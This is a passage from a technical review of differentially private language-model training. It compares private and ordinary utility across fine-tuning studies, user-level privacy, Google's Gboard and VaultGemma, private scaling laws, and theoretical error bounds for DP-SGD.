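|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Phrase coverage | 5.3 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 24.1 |
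| | Similarity | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| | BLEU-1 | 0.237 | 0.238 | 0.239 | 0.334 |
| Llama-2-7B | Phrase coverage | 17.5 | 14.0 | 15.5 | 12.9 |
| | Similarity | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| | BLEU-1 | 0.311 | 0.308 | 0.353 | 0.255 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Phrase coverage | 21.9 | 20.1 | 21.3 | 19.2 |
| | Similarity | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| | BLEU-1 | 0.216 | 0.214 | 0.215 | 0.247 |

GPT-2 Large's phrase coverage was about three quarters lower with differentially private fine-tuning than with ordinary fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B lost some BLEU-1 and almost nothing on the other metrics, and Llama-2-7B scored better with privacy than without it.

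The newer models' scores on clinical text barely change between ε = 1 and ε = 8, which suggests that private fine-tuning taught the models little at any budget. The scores are therefore weak evidence that newer models have closed the gap. The training set was tiny, and limited GPU memory kept batches to eight notes, so the noise on each update was large. The Llama models may already have been able to write a plausible note from key phrases, but the tables have no scores from before fine-tuning to check this against.

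The test also favours memorisation, because Sarkar and colleagues took the prompts from the same 1,304 notes that they used for fine-tuning and scored each output against the original note. A non-private model that had memorised a note would score well, so some of GPT-2's drop in score under DP may come from reduced memorisation, which is what DP is meant to achieve. They did not test whether the generated notes would be useful to a clinician or for training medical software, and they warn against treating their scores as a measure of that usefulness.

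### Protecting everything one person wrote

In user-level DP, the privacy unit is everything one person contributed, rather than a single example. Ganesh and Charles explain in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (2025) that this is strictly harder than example-level DP and needs significantly more noise.

User-level protection has to hide everything a person contributed, which is difficult when some people write far more than others. In the version of the Enron emails prepared for *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the median sender wrote two emails and the most prolific wrote 5,049. Adding enough noise to hide that one sender would obscure what the model could learn from everyone else. The usual solution is to cap each person's contribution, which discards much of the text from the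 people who wrote the most.

There are two main ways to train after setting a cap of G examples per person:

1. Run DP-SGD on individual examples as usual, with enough extra noise to hide all G examples from one person.
2. Draw a random batch of people instead of examples. Average the gradients of up to G examples from each person, clip that average once, and add noise to the sum over people.

The second method's privacy accounting is based on people instead of examples. Enron has 240,173 emails but only about 18,000 senders. A batch of 1,000 is 0.4% of the emails but 5.5% of the senders, so the noise multiplier has to rise.

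Averaging each person's gradients can make up for this. Suppose each step computes B gradients, so the second method uses B/G people. Let L₁ be the length of the longest single-example gradient and L₂ the length of the longest average for one person. If each method sets its clipping norm to its own maximum length, the noise on the final update has a standard deviation of σ₁L₁/B in the first method and Gσ₂L₂/B in the second, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the noise multipliers that give the same user-level guarantee. If one person's gradients all point in the same direction, L₂ equals L₁ and averaging doesn't reduce the noise. If they are at right angles to one another, L₂ is L₁/√G. With 16 examples per person, the average is then a quarter as long and needs a quarter of the noise it would need if the gradients were aligned.

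Charles and colleagues improved the privacy accounting for the first method by deriving its exact user-level guarantee, under which ε grows almost in proportion to the cap. The generic conversion researchers used before made ε grow exponentially.

They compared the two methods on a model with 350 million weights. One dataset was 135.8 million posts by 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The other was about 700,000 news articles, with each of 8,759 websites counted as a user. The second method usually did better, especially with small ε or a lot of computing power. The best cap for the first method was close to the median number of examples per user, 183 on Stack Overflow and 16 on the news data. The largest contributors had 194,200 and 24,400 examples, so nearly all of their text went unused.

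With the second method, sampling more people worked better than taking more text from each. On Stack Overflow at ε = 4, 64 examples from each of 4,096 people gave a lower loss than 256 examples from each of 1,000 people, with about the same computation. Loss at this ε ranged from roughly 3.5 in the smallest runs to 3.3 in the largest, equivalent to perplexities of about 33 and 27.

Both methods clearly beat the pretrained model, so private fine-tuning is worthwhile. But these results don't measure the utility gap, because the main comparison is with no fine-tuning. The ε values for the news data are also partly hypothetical. The dataset had few users, so Charles and colleagues calculated ε as if it had ten times as many.

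Chua and colleagues did include non-private runs. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 with LoRA on the Enron emails, with the sender as the privacy unit, and on BookSum, a collection of book summaries, with the book as the unit. The table shows perplexity for both methods with 10 records per unit.

| Data | Method | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | Non-private | Gap at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | 1, sampling emails | 35.23 | 28.51 | 19.53 | 46% |
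| Enron | 2, sampling senders | 34.01 | 29.87 | 18.64 | 60% |
| BookSum | 1, sampling summaries | 27.31 | 27.00 | 25.62 | 5% |
| BookSum | 2, sampling books | 27.38 | 27.01 | 24.12 | 12% |

The two datasets offer a rough test of the overlap argument. Before fine-tuning, GPT-2's average perplexity was 34 on randomly chosen BookSum records and 215 on Enron emails. A few very strange emails could account for much of the Enron average, but the emails were evidently further from what the model had learned. The utility gap is far wider on Enron, as Tramèr and colleagues would predict. The number of privacy units can't explain this, because BookSum has only about 184 books, which should make private training harder. The gap on BookSum is probably small because fine-tuning on it helped little, with or without privacy.

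The cap on emails per sender involves a trade-off. Under the first method, raising it from 2 to 10 lowered the non-private perplexity on Enron from 23.00 to 19.53, so discarding text hurts performance even without noise. Raising the cap also lowered perplexity at ε = 8, from 30.13 to 28.51. At ε = 1, however, a cap of 5 gave 34.26, which was better than the results for caps of 2 and 10.

Chua and colleagues also looked at a more sophisticated algorithm with the best known theoretical guarantee. It adds less noise when most people's gradients are close together. It would have helped on these datasets only if the distances between gradients had been less than a tenth of the clipping norm, but they were about equal to the norm. The theory also assumes that everyone's text comes from the same distribution, whereas people write differently from one another.

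These results don't show how much utility is lost by moving from example-level to user-level protection, because the table has no example-level run on the same data. Kunwar and colleagues found an example-level gap of 7.65 points on Enron at ε = 5 with LoRA. That is a little smaller than the user-level gap of 9 to 11 points here at the looser ε = 8, but the two studies prepared the emails differently and used different batch sizes. Both user-level studies shuffled their data, although their privacy accounting assumes random sampling, so the true protection may be weaker than the stated ε.

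### Keyboard models in production

The best-documented use of DP language models in a product is Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2023) describes more than twenty models that suggest the next word or re-rank candidate words as someone types. The models have between 2.4 and 6.4 million weights, less than a thousandth as many as Llama-3.1-8B.

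Google trains them by federated learning, in which phones compute updates on their own data and send only the updates to a server. The privacy unit is the device, so the guarantee covers everything someone types on one phone. Phones take part only when they are charging and on a suitable connection, so Google can't sample them at random, as DP-SGD's privacy accounting requires. It therefore uses DP-FTRL, a related algorithm that clips each phone's update but adds noise correlated from one round to the next. The guarantee depends on how often each phone takes part and how long it waits between rounds.

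The guarantees are moderate by the field's conventions. The re-ranking models have ε between 5.1 and 9.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. For the next-word models, Xu and colleagues report a different measure of privacy loss. The standard conversion gives upper bounds on ε of about 5 to 15 at the same δ, so some of these models may exceed the limit of 10 that Ponomareva and colleagues call reasonable.

The reported loss of utility is close to zero. In live tests, users of the private US English model picked its suggestions 0.39% less often than those of the earlier non-private neural model, while its predictions matched what people typed 0.11% more often. A second US English version with less than a fifth of the privacy loss did about as well. The private models for Brazilian Portuguese and Indian English slightly beat their non-private predecessors on both measures. In five European languages, the private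 models improved accuracy by 7.7% to 12.5%, but the systems they replaced were n-gram models, which predict words from counts of short word sequences.

Scale explains much of this. Each round combines updates from at least 6,500 phones, drawn from populations that Google estimates at 0.8 to 16.6 million. For several languages, Xu and colleagues compared 500 phones per round at a noise multiplier of 0.54 with 6,500 phones at a multiplier of 7. The noise per phone was almost the same in both cases, and so was the final quality. Google could therefore get a much stronger guarantee by using more phones, without making the model worse, but a hospital with 1,304 notes doesn't have that option.

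Pretraining on public web text also saved about 1,000 rounds of training. That makes the live tests harder to interpret, because they compare each new model with the one Google had deployed before, and the two may differ in pretraining and training length as well as privacy. Any improvement from pretraining or training length would hide some of the utility lost to noise.

Deployed models are also a selected group. Xu and colleagues advise choosing the largest amount of noise that still meets a utility target, so a task on which privacy greatly reduced utility would be less likely to lead to a launch. Outsiders learn little about any models that missed the target.

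The results may not extend to larger models that write whole replies. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) suggests that for features built on generative models, Google may rely more on secure hardware that keeps data hidden while processing it.

Companies rarely publish a non-private version of the same model trained on the same data, and sometimes they no longer have one. When Google updated its next-word model for Spanish in Spain, it could compare the new model only with an earlier private one. Google now requires DP for every new neural language model in Gboard, so no new non-private models will replace those used as baselines in 2023.

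## Model size, data size and compute

Google can strengthen the privacy of its keyboard models by including more phones in each round of training. Most organisations can't add people to their data, but they can start from a larger pretrained model, which usually scores higher after private fine-tuning. When models are trained privately from scratch, much smaller ones work best. With a limit of about 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model has around 100 million weights, compared with around 10 billion for the best ordinary one. The fine-tuning and from-scratch results are compatible because the studies hold different things fixed, and only the fine-tuning studies start from pretrained models.

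### Larger models in fine-tuning

Researchers had reason to expect larger models to do worse under private training. The length of the noise vector in DP-SGD grows with the square root of the number of trained weights, and small, simple models had done best in several earlier experiments.

*Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* reports the opposite result, that larger models do better under private fine-tuning, as one of its main findings. It tested four sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1.5 billion weights. On DART at ε = 6.8, the private BLEU score rose with every increase in size, from 38.5 to 43.8. The gap between private and non-private scores shrank from 5.1 points for GPT-2-Medium to 4.3 for GPT-2-XL. The paper gives no non-private score for the smallest model.

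The rise in private scores is better established than the narrowing of the gap. The researchers copied most of the non-private scores from an earlier paper and ran only the GPT-2-XL baseline themselves. The baselines on DART are also odd, because ordinary GPT-2-Medium has a better perplexity (2.67) than GPT-2-XL (2.83). On E2E, private and non-private perplexity both improve with model size, as expected, and private perplexity is about 26% higher for all three models.

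The RoBERTa models give clearer evidence of a narrowing gap. Moving from RoBERTa-Base (125 million weights) to RoBERTa-Large (355 million) reduced the gap on all four classification tasks, from 4.1 to 2.4 points on MNLI, 2.6 to 1.1 on SST-2, 6.2 to 4.8 on QQP and 5.5 to 3.9 on QNLI.

In 2026, Sha and colleagues, who developed a method for choosing which layers to train, reported a similar pattern in private accuracy. With only 1,024 training examples from MNLI at ε = 5, full fine-tuning reached 57.5% with DistilRoBERTa (a compressed version of RoBERTa-Base), 71.0% with RoBERTa-Base and 77.7% with RoBERTa-Large. LoRA scored 3.8 points lower than full fine-tuning on the smallest model and 2.1 points higher on the largest. The comparison doesn't include non-private runs, and non-private accuracy would probably also rise with model size, so these scores don't show whether the gap narrowed.

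Within one family, the larger model has usually also learned more in pretraining, and that is probably what helps, rather than the number of weights. In the same experiments, OPT-350M, which has about as many weights as RoBERTa-Large but comes from another family, reached only 47.5% on MNLI with full private fine-tuning, compared with about 33% for guessing. In *Exploring the Limits of Differentially Private Deep Learning with Group-wise Clipping*, He, Li and colleagues (2022) expect better-pretrained small models to catch up with today's large ones.

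### GPT-3

In the largest test of this kind, He et al. used LoRA to fine-tune GPT-2-XL and the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. They trained on SAMSum, a collection of chat conversations with summaries that has fewer than 15,000 training examples.

GPT-3 is too large for one processor. Clipping an example's gradient in the usual way requires the length of the whole gradient, so the processors must exchange lengths, which slows training considerably. The researchers instead had each processor clip its own piece of the gradient to a separate limit. With K pieces, the noise on each piece has a standard deviation of σ√K times that piece's limit, so the processors can clip and add noise without communicating. The privacy guarantee still covers the whole model.

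The utility gap was far smaller for GPT-3 than for GPT-2-XL. At ε = 4, private fine-tuning lowered ROUGE-L by 8.5% for GPT-3 and 24% for GPT-2-XL. At ε = 1, the drops were 10% and 36%, and GPT-3 scored 41.3, higher than the 39.4 GPT-2-XL scored when fine-tuned without privacy.

Fine-tuning also substantially improved the score here, whereas on some tasks the gap is small because there is little to learn. GPT-3 scored 20.9 with no fine-tuning and no examples, and 45.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. Private fine-tuning at ε = 1 kept 82% of that gain. There was less reason to fine-tune under a very strict privacy budget. At ε = 0.25 the private model scored 35.7, barely above the 34.2 that GPT-3 reached with four example conversations in its prompt.

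The comparison covers only two models, which differ in pretraining and clipping method as well as size. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and is much weaker than the models in wide use in December 2026, but it still seems to be the largest language model with published scores for both private and ordinary fine-tuning.

### Results that don't fit

Some newer studies find no steady benefit from size. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama models with one, three and eight billion weights on German hospital discharge summaries to write each patient's follow-up plan. They scored the output with BERTScore, which compares its meaning with that of the real plan. At ε = 6 the private score rose with size, but the gap was 1.5 points for the smallest model, 3.0 for the middle one and 2.4 for the largest. Private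 training kept 92%, 83% and 93% of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning. Repeated runs of the smallest model varied by only a few tenths of a point, but the larger models had one run each, so the order of the three gaps is uncertain.

The table lists the comparisons across sizes that include both private and ordinary scores. For the GPT-2 series, it gives only the smallest and largest models that have both.

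| Source | Task and metric | ε | Model | Private | Non-private | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* | MNLI, accuracy | 6.7 | RoBERTa-Base | 83.5 | 87.6 | 4.1 |
| | | | RoBERTa-Large | 87.8 | 90.2 | 2.4 |
| | DART, BLEU | 6.8 | GPT-2-Medium | 42.0 | 47.1 | 5.1 |
| | | | GPT-2-XL | 43.8 | 48.1 | 4.3 |
| | E2E, perplexity | 6.0 | GPT-2-Medium | 4.02 | 3.19 | 0.83 |
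| | | | GPT-2-XL | 3.79 | 3.01 | 0.78 |
| He and colleagues | SAMSum, ROUGE-L | 1 | GPT-2-XL | 25.3 | 39.4 | 14.1 |
| | | | GPT-3 | 41.3 | 45.9 | 4.6 |
| | | 4 | GPT-2-XL | 29.9 | 39.4 | 9.5 |
| | | | GPT-3 | 42.0 | 45.9 | 3.9 |
| Szep and colleagues | Discharge summaries, BERTScore × 100 | 6 | Llama-3.2-1B | 69.9 | 71.5 | 1.5 |
| | | | Llama-3.2-3B | 70.0 | 73.0 | 3.0 |
| | | | Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 | 73.9 | 2.4 |

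*SynBench* (2025), a benchmark for private text generation, covers Llama models of the same three sizes. The larger models generally produced more useful text without privacy. With privacy they were no longer reliably better, and on one dataset the smallest model performed best at every ε up to 4.

Das and colleagues report larger utility losses for Llama2-7B than for smaller models in their customer-service experiments. Even with little noise, private training gave only limited improvement in Llama2-7B's predictions, and they warn that such training may not converge in larger models. They set noise levels directly and did not compare the models at a stated ε. They trained all the weights and used a clipping norm of 0.01 for every model. A better clipping norm for Llama2-7B might have reduced its losses.

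*Bigger Is Not Better Under Differential Privacy*, by Su, Guo and colleagues, reports that private LoRA fine-tuning failed on a model with eleven billion weights that handles both images and text. They tested ε from 1 to 1,000 by changing only the noise, keeping the batch size, clipping norm and all other settings fixed. Because unsuitable settings can reduce private training to near-random performance, the result shows that a standard recipe can fail at this size, but not that size caused the failure.

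### The best size when training from scratch

McKenna and colleagues studied model size in private training from scratch by fitting a scaling law. Scaling laws predict a model's loss from its size and the resources used to train it, and developers use them to decide how large a model to train. The study used BERT models, which learn to fill in words missing from a text, with 4.5 million to 778 million weights.

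1. Train the models with batches of 1,024 sequences for up to 128,000 steps, at 18 noise-batch ratios from 2⁻⁶ down to 2⁻²³, and once without noise. Record the loss every 100 steps.
2. Smooth the measurements so that loss always falls with more steps and rises with more noise. Extend each curve beyond the last step with the formula L = E + A/T^α, where T is the number of steps, E is the level that the loss approaches, and A and α come from the fit.
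3. Interpolate between the measurements. This gives a function that estimates the loss for any model size, number of steps and noise-batch ratio in the range.
4. Choose a compute budget, meaning a total number of arithmetic operations. A run takes about 6 × M × B × S × T operations, where M is the number of weights, B the batch size and S the sequence length, here 512 tokens. List the combinations of M, B and T that use up the budget.
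5. For each combination, use privacy accounting to find the noise-batch ratio that the chosen ε and dataset size require. Look up the loss and keep the combination with the lowest.

The method trains at one batch size and predicts results at others. This works if batch size affects the loss almost entirely through the noise-batch ratio, which is plausible when privacy noise is much larger than the random variation between batches. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning* (2026), a study of an alternative to Adam, supports this assumption with measurements from private training of a language model with about 30 million weights, where the privacy noise was 26 to 192 times as large as an upper bound on the variation from sampling. McKenna and colleagues note that their method may understate the benefit of very large batches.

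The table shows three ways to spend 10¹⁹ operations on a dataset of ten million sequences.

| Model | Weights | Steps | Batch size | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BertLarge | 335 million | 7,500 | 1,295 | 1 |
| BertMedium | 41 million | 5,000 | 15,879 | 8 |
| BertTiny | 4.5 million | 2,500 | 283,061 | 71 |

The first combination is close to the optimum under scaling laws for ordinary training, and it gives very poor results at most privacy budgets. BertLarge uses so many operations per sequence that its batches have to be small, which leaves a lot of noise in the average gradient. BertTiny's batches have little noise, but it is too small to learn as much. The best combination depends on ε. A run chosen with the fitted law used a fifth of the compute and did about as well as the best of these three.

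At 10²² operations and 100 million sequences, the best private model has about 10⁸ weights, while ordinary scaling laws give about 10¹⁰. The rule of thumb for ordinary training is 20 tokens per weight, but the best private runs with ε between 1 and 10 typically use 1,000 to 100,000. Even at ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, the best ratio of tokens to weights behaves more like the ratio at ε = 1 than the ratio in ordinary training.

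### The limit on compute

More compute keeps lowering the loss in ordinary training, even at the largest scales, but in private training it eventually stops helping. With 100 million sequences and ε = 1, McKenna and colleagues put this limit at about 10²⁰ operations, where the best model has 114 million weights.

Extra compute reduces the noise mainly by allowing larger batches, and the returns diminish once a batch includes a large share of the dataset. Even a batch that included every record would need some noise. More data or a larger ε lets extra compute reduce the noise further, but with fixed compute, increasing either one brings diminishing and eventually negligible reductions in noise. The noise-batch ratio falls steadily only when compute grows along with the data or ε.

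To train a model with a billion weights optimally, McKenna and colleagues suggest using data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and about 10²³ operations. They contrast this with an ordinary scaling law, under which about two billion examples would be enough for a model with 20 billion weights.

### VaultGemma

Google used an updated version of this scaling law to train VaultGemma 1B, which has about a billion weights. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes it as the largest open model trained with DP from the start. For each configuration, the updated method fits a curve to the results from seven learning rates instead of choosing the best of three. It predicted the final loss to within 1%.

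The privacy budget is ε = 2 at δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document can fill several sequences, and some documents appear in the training mixture up to seven times, so the guarantee for a whole document can be weaker. Training took 100,000 steps with an expected batch of 517,989 sequences, or about 53 trillion tokens in total. This is about 53,000 tokens per weight, within the range McKenna and colleagues found.

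The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of similar size, and with the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 from 2019. All scores are percentages. ARC-E contains easy school science questions, HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a passage, SIQA tests social common sense, and TriviaQA tests factual knowledge.

| Model | ARC-E | HellaSwag | SIQA | TriviaQA |
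|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 51.8 | 39.1 | 46.2 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 71.3 | 61.0 | 49.3 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 51.1 | 47.9 | – | 6.0 |

VaultGemma is close to GPT-2 on ARC-E, better on TriviaQA and clearly worse on HellaSwag. The team concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 1B most on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall.

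These differences are only a rough measure of how much performance was lost to privacy. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* points out that VaultGemma has no exactly matched ordinary counterpart. Gemma 2 has the same pretraining data mixture, but its small version has two billion weights. Gemma 3 1B is about the same size as VaultGemma, but Google trained it on a different mixture and with a newer recipe.

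A comparison at equal size also leaves out most of the extra compute that private training uses. VaultGemma's training took about 3 × 10²³ operations by the formula above. At 20 tokens per weight, the same number of operations would train an ordinary model with about 50 billion weights, which would be far better than Gemma 3 1B.

VaultGemma measures the effect of privacy on pretraining, where the model learns everything from noisy updates. Its 20-point deficit on ARC-E therefore doesn't indicate how much accuracy Gemma 3 1B would lose if a hospital fine-tuned it privately on its own notes.

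### Why the two settings differ

The studies conflict partly because they hold different things fixed. McKenna and colleagues fix the compute, so a model ten times larger has to train on a tenth as many tokens, with smaller batches or fewer steps. In the GPT-2 comparisons, every model on a given task had the same batch size and number of passes through the data, so the noise-batch ratio was the same for all of them. GPT-2-XL has 13 times as many weights as the smallest GPT-2 and needed roughly 13 times the compute, but the comparisons did not adjust for this.

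The difference in accounting can't be the whole explanation, because McKenna and colleagues find that at a modest ε, even with unlimited compute, there is eventually no reason to train a larger model from scratch. Pretraining probably explains much of the rest. A model trained from scratch has to learn grammar, facts and everything else from the private data. The size of the dataset and ε limit how much it can learn through the noise, and a small model is enough to hold that amount. In fine-tuning, the larger model has already learned more from public text, without noise, and only has to adapt to the task during private training. This fits Li and colleagues' runs on E2E, where pretraining removed most of the gap with no change in model size.

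A third difference is that many fine-tuning runs train only a small share of the weights. In the 2021 experiments, private training updated less than 1% of RoBERTa-Large's weights, so most of the larger model's extra weights received no noise. This helps to explain why larger models did no worse, but the 2026 RoBERTa results also improved with size when DP-SGD trained every weight.

A direct test would train models of several sizes, with and without pretraining, on the same private data with the same ε and compute budget. None of these studies did that, so the explanation based on starting points remains an inference.

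### The number of private records

The utility gap also tends to be wider when there are fewer private training examples. GPT-2-XL lost 9% of its BLEU score on DART, which has 62,000 training examples, at ε = 6.8, and 24% of its ROUGE-L score on SAMSum, which has fewer than 15,000, at ε = 4. The tasks, metrics and privacy budgets also differ, so the number of examples explains only part of the difference.

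Szep and colleagues fine-tuned the same one-billion-weight Llama on three datasets at ε = 6, and private training did worst on the smallest. It kept 46% of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning on 2,553 pathology reports, from which the model had to extract structured information, compared with 84% on about 30,000 synthetic financial documents and 92% on the 26,306 discharge summaries. The last two datasets are similar in size, so something else, such as the task or the metric, must explain the difference between them.

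McKenna and colleagues list fine-tuning first among the questions they leave to future work, and there still seemed to be no scaling law for it as of December 2026. The closest later work is *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (2026), which gives rules for adjusting training settings as the model gets wider or the batch gets larger. The rules don't cover depth, although larger language models are usually both deeper and wider. Noise builds up from layer to layer, and the paper leaves open whether any rule for depth could work. The rules also assume that noise dominates the updates, so only the adjustments for clipping apply to training with very large batches, like VaultGemma's.

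A team that wants to fine-tune on 10,000 patient records has no formula for the best model size. It can compare several sizes on its own records, which uses up some of the privacy budget, or on public data that may not resemble those records.

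## What the mathematics predicts

No existing theory predicts how many points of accuracy a private fine-tuning run will lose. Theorists have proved limits, each under assumptions that real fine-tuning only partly meets. Two of them, a worst-case limit for convex problems and a limit for data with many rare cases, apply to every differentially private method, so a better algorithm cannot remove them. The others come from the way DP-SGD clips gradients and adds noise, and a different algorithm might avoid them.

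### One noisy step

A simple bound shows how clipping and noise affect a single update. It assumes the loss F is β-smooth, meaning its gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance the weights move.

1. Smoothness gives F(θ + Δ) ≤ F(θ) + ⟨∇F, Δ⟩ + (β/2)‖Δ‖² for any move Δ. Here θ stands for the weights and ∇F for the true gradient over all the training data. The inner product ⟨∇F, Δ⟩ is positive when the two vectors point roughly the same way and negative when they point in opposite ways.
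2. DP-SGD moves the weights by Δ = −η(g + z), where η is the learning rate, g is the average clipped gradient and z is the noise. With d trained weights, z has d coordinates, each with a standard deviation of σC/B.
3. Averaged over the noise, z is zero, so it drops out of the inner product. Its squared length does not drop out, and averages dσ²C²/B².

The expected loss after the step is therefore at most

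F(θ) − η⟨∇F, g⟩ + (βη²/2)(‖g‖² + dσ²C²/B²)

The middle term is the progress the step makes. Clipping changes it through g, and noise adds the penalty dσ²C²/B² at the end. Sha and colleagues use a bound of this form to analyse their method, but they leave out the division by B², so their penalty is for noise on the summed gradient rather than the average.

With σ = 0.6, C = 1 and a batch of 1,000, each coordinate of the noise has a standard deviation of 0.0006. The noise vector has a length of about 0.6 over a million trained weights and about 19 over a billion. The average clipped gradient is never longer than 1, so in the larger model the noise is at least about 19 times as long.

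Suppose that clipping does no harm, the average gradient has length 1, and the learning rate is chosen to maximize the guaranteed fall in the loss. Noise then reduces that guaranteed fall to 1/(1 + noise length²) of what it would be without noise, which is 74% for a million weights and 0.3% for a billion. In practice the average gradient is usually shorter than 1, because the gradients of different examples point in different directions, and the fraction is then smaller. With an average gradient of length 0.1, it is 1/37 even for a million weights.

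Training fewer weights reduces both the penalty and the progress, because the update can follow only the part of the gradient in the trained weights. Sha and colleagues' results fit this trade-off. When they varied how many layers of RoBERTa to train privately on MNLI at ε = 5, accuracy rose steeply between 9 and 11 layers, peaked at 15 and then declined.

Smaller steps look like a way out, since progress grows with η and the penalty with η². Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps moves the weights the same total distance with half the total penalty. But twice as many steps also require about twice the noise variance for the same ε, which cancels the saving. By the privacy theorem of Abadi and colleagues, once batches are large enough, the noise on the average has a standard deviation of roughly √(T·log(1/δ))/(nε) per coordinate, where T is the number of steps and n the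 number of training examples. Added up over a run, the penalty is then proportional to

d·log(1/δ)/(n²ε²)

The batch size and the number of steps drop out, leaving only the number of trained weights, the amount of data and the privacy budget.

### The worst case for convex problems

The same three quantities appear in a limit that holds for every private algorithm. In *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014) studied convex problems, in which the loss is bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys to get stuck in. They assumed that no example's loss changes faster than a fixed rate and that the weights stay inside a bounded region. They scaled both the rate and the width of the region to 1, so the average loss can exceed the best possible value by at most 1.

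For every (ε, δ)-private algorithm with δ well below 1/n, there is a dataset on which the average loss exceeds the best possible value by an amount of order

√d/(nε)

or by about 1 if that is smaller. The algorithm fails in this way with probability at least one third. The paper states the result for the sum of the losses, which is n times larger.

The proof uses a simple problem in which every record is a list of d entries, each either 1/√d or −1/√d. The loss is lowest when the weights point in the same direction as the average record, so good weights reveal d averages, one for each entry. Earlier theorems limit how accurately any private algorithm can release that many averages from n records, so they also limit how good privately trained weights can be.

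Ignoring constants and logarithms, the predicted excess loss from training a million weights at ε = 1 is about 1 with 1,024 examples, which is total failure, and 0.01 with 100,000 examples. At the same ε, a model with a billion weights would need about three million examples to reach 0.01.

Bassily and colleagues also show that noisy gradient descent reaches this limit, up to logarithmic factors, if it runs for about n² steps on one example at a time, so no private method could do much better on these problems than this relative of DP-SGD. Without the small allowance δ, the limit is much worse, at d/(nε), and training a million weights would fail completely even with 100,000 examples. With δ, the limit improves to d/(n²ε²) if the loss curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction.

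Private fine-tuning often does far better than the worst case. Sha and colleagues privately trained all 355 million weights of RoBERTa-Large on 1,024 examples at ε = 1. Here √d/(nε) is about 18, so the worst case is total failure, but the model scored 93.0% on SST-2 and 76.3% on MNLI. Training began with 300 steps without DP, which may account for some of that accuracy. These results are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that each algorithm does badly on some dataset. The theorem also concerns convex problems, and fine-tuning a language model is not convex.

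### Gradients that concentrate in a few directions

The one-step bound treats the loss as equally curved in every direction, so noise does the same harm in each of the d coordinates. If the loss is flat in most directions, noise in those directions moves the weights but has little effect on the model's predictions. If only 100 of the billion directions in the earlier example had any curvature, the penalty for noise would fall from 360 to 0.000036.

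*When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a theorem for convex problems. Its condition uses G_k, the greatest length that the gradient of the average loss can still have after the k most important directions are removed. G_k falls quickly as k grows if gradients are concentrated in a few directions, but stays close to the full length G₀ until k is nearly d if they are spread evenly.

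For any k, learning in the top k directions adds about √k/(nε) to the excess loss, which is the earlier limit with k in place of d. The remaining directions add an error that depends on how fast G_k falls. If G_k is at most G₀/k, the two terms balance at k = (nε)^(2/3), and the total excess loss is at most about (nε)^(−2/3), which does not depend on the number of weights. More generally, the bound is independent of the number of weights if G_k falls at least as fast as k^(−c) for some c above one half.

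The table compares the two results at ε = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. The worst case is a lower bound on any private algorithm's error on the hardest dataset, and the last column is an upper bound on DP-SGD's error when G_k ≤ G₀/k.

| Trained weights | Examples | Worst case | Concentrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,024 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
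| 1 billion | 1,024 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 billion | 100,000 | 0.3 | 0.0005 |

Concentrated gradients remove the dependence on the number of parameters, d, only when the weights are free to move anywhere. In Bassily and colleagues' hard problem, the weights are confined to a bounded region, and the dependence on d remains even though the gradient of the average loss always points in a single direction. One explanation is that noise in the other directions uses up the limited room inside the region and leaves little for movement in the useful one. Fine-tuning normally has no such boundary, and the error is then proportional to the distance between the starting weights and the best ones. That would favour pretrained models, which presumably start closer to a good solution.

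Li, Liu and colleagues checked the condition on DistilRoBERTa, which they fine-tuned on SST-2 at ε = 8. They trained about seven million weights and reached roughly 90% accuracy, against 92% without privacy. Over 2,000 updates they recorded the average clipped gradient before adding noise, then found the directions that accounted for most of its variation. They repeated the private training but kept only the part of each gradient that lay in the top 10, 20 or 100 directions, while still adding noise to all seven million weights. With 100 directions, the model performed as well as it had in the original private training.

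This is good evidence that the useful signal occupies a tiny part of the space, at least for one small model on an easy task. It is weaker evidence for the theorem's exact condition, which the paper cautions the experiment does not fully validate. The strength of successive directions fell roughly as k^(−0.6), but G_k measures everything left over after the first k directions, which shrinks more slowly. If the fitted rate continued indefinitely, G_k would fall only as about k^(−0.1), while the theorem requires k^(−0.5). The theorem also assumes a convex loss and at least n² steps on single examples, or ten billion steps for a dataset of 100,000.

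Even so, gradient concentration is a plausible reason why larger pretrained models do no worse in private fine-tuning. It does not imply that they should do better, and the experiment did not test whether gradients are less concentrated when a model trains from scratch.

### When clipping points the wrong way

Noise averages out over many steps, but the error from clipping may not. *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (Chen, Wu and Hong, 2020) gives an example with a single weight x and three training examples. Each example's loss is half the squared distance between x and one of the points −3, −3 and 9, so the average loss is lowest at their mean, x = 1.

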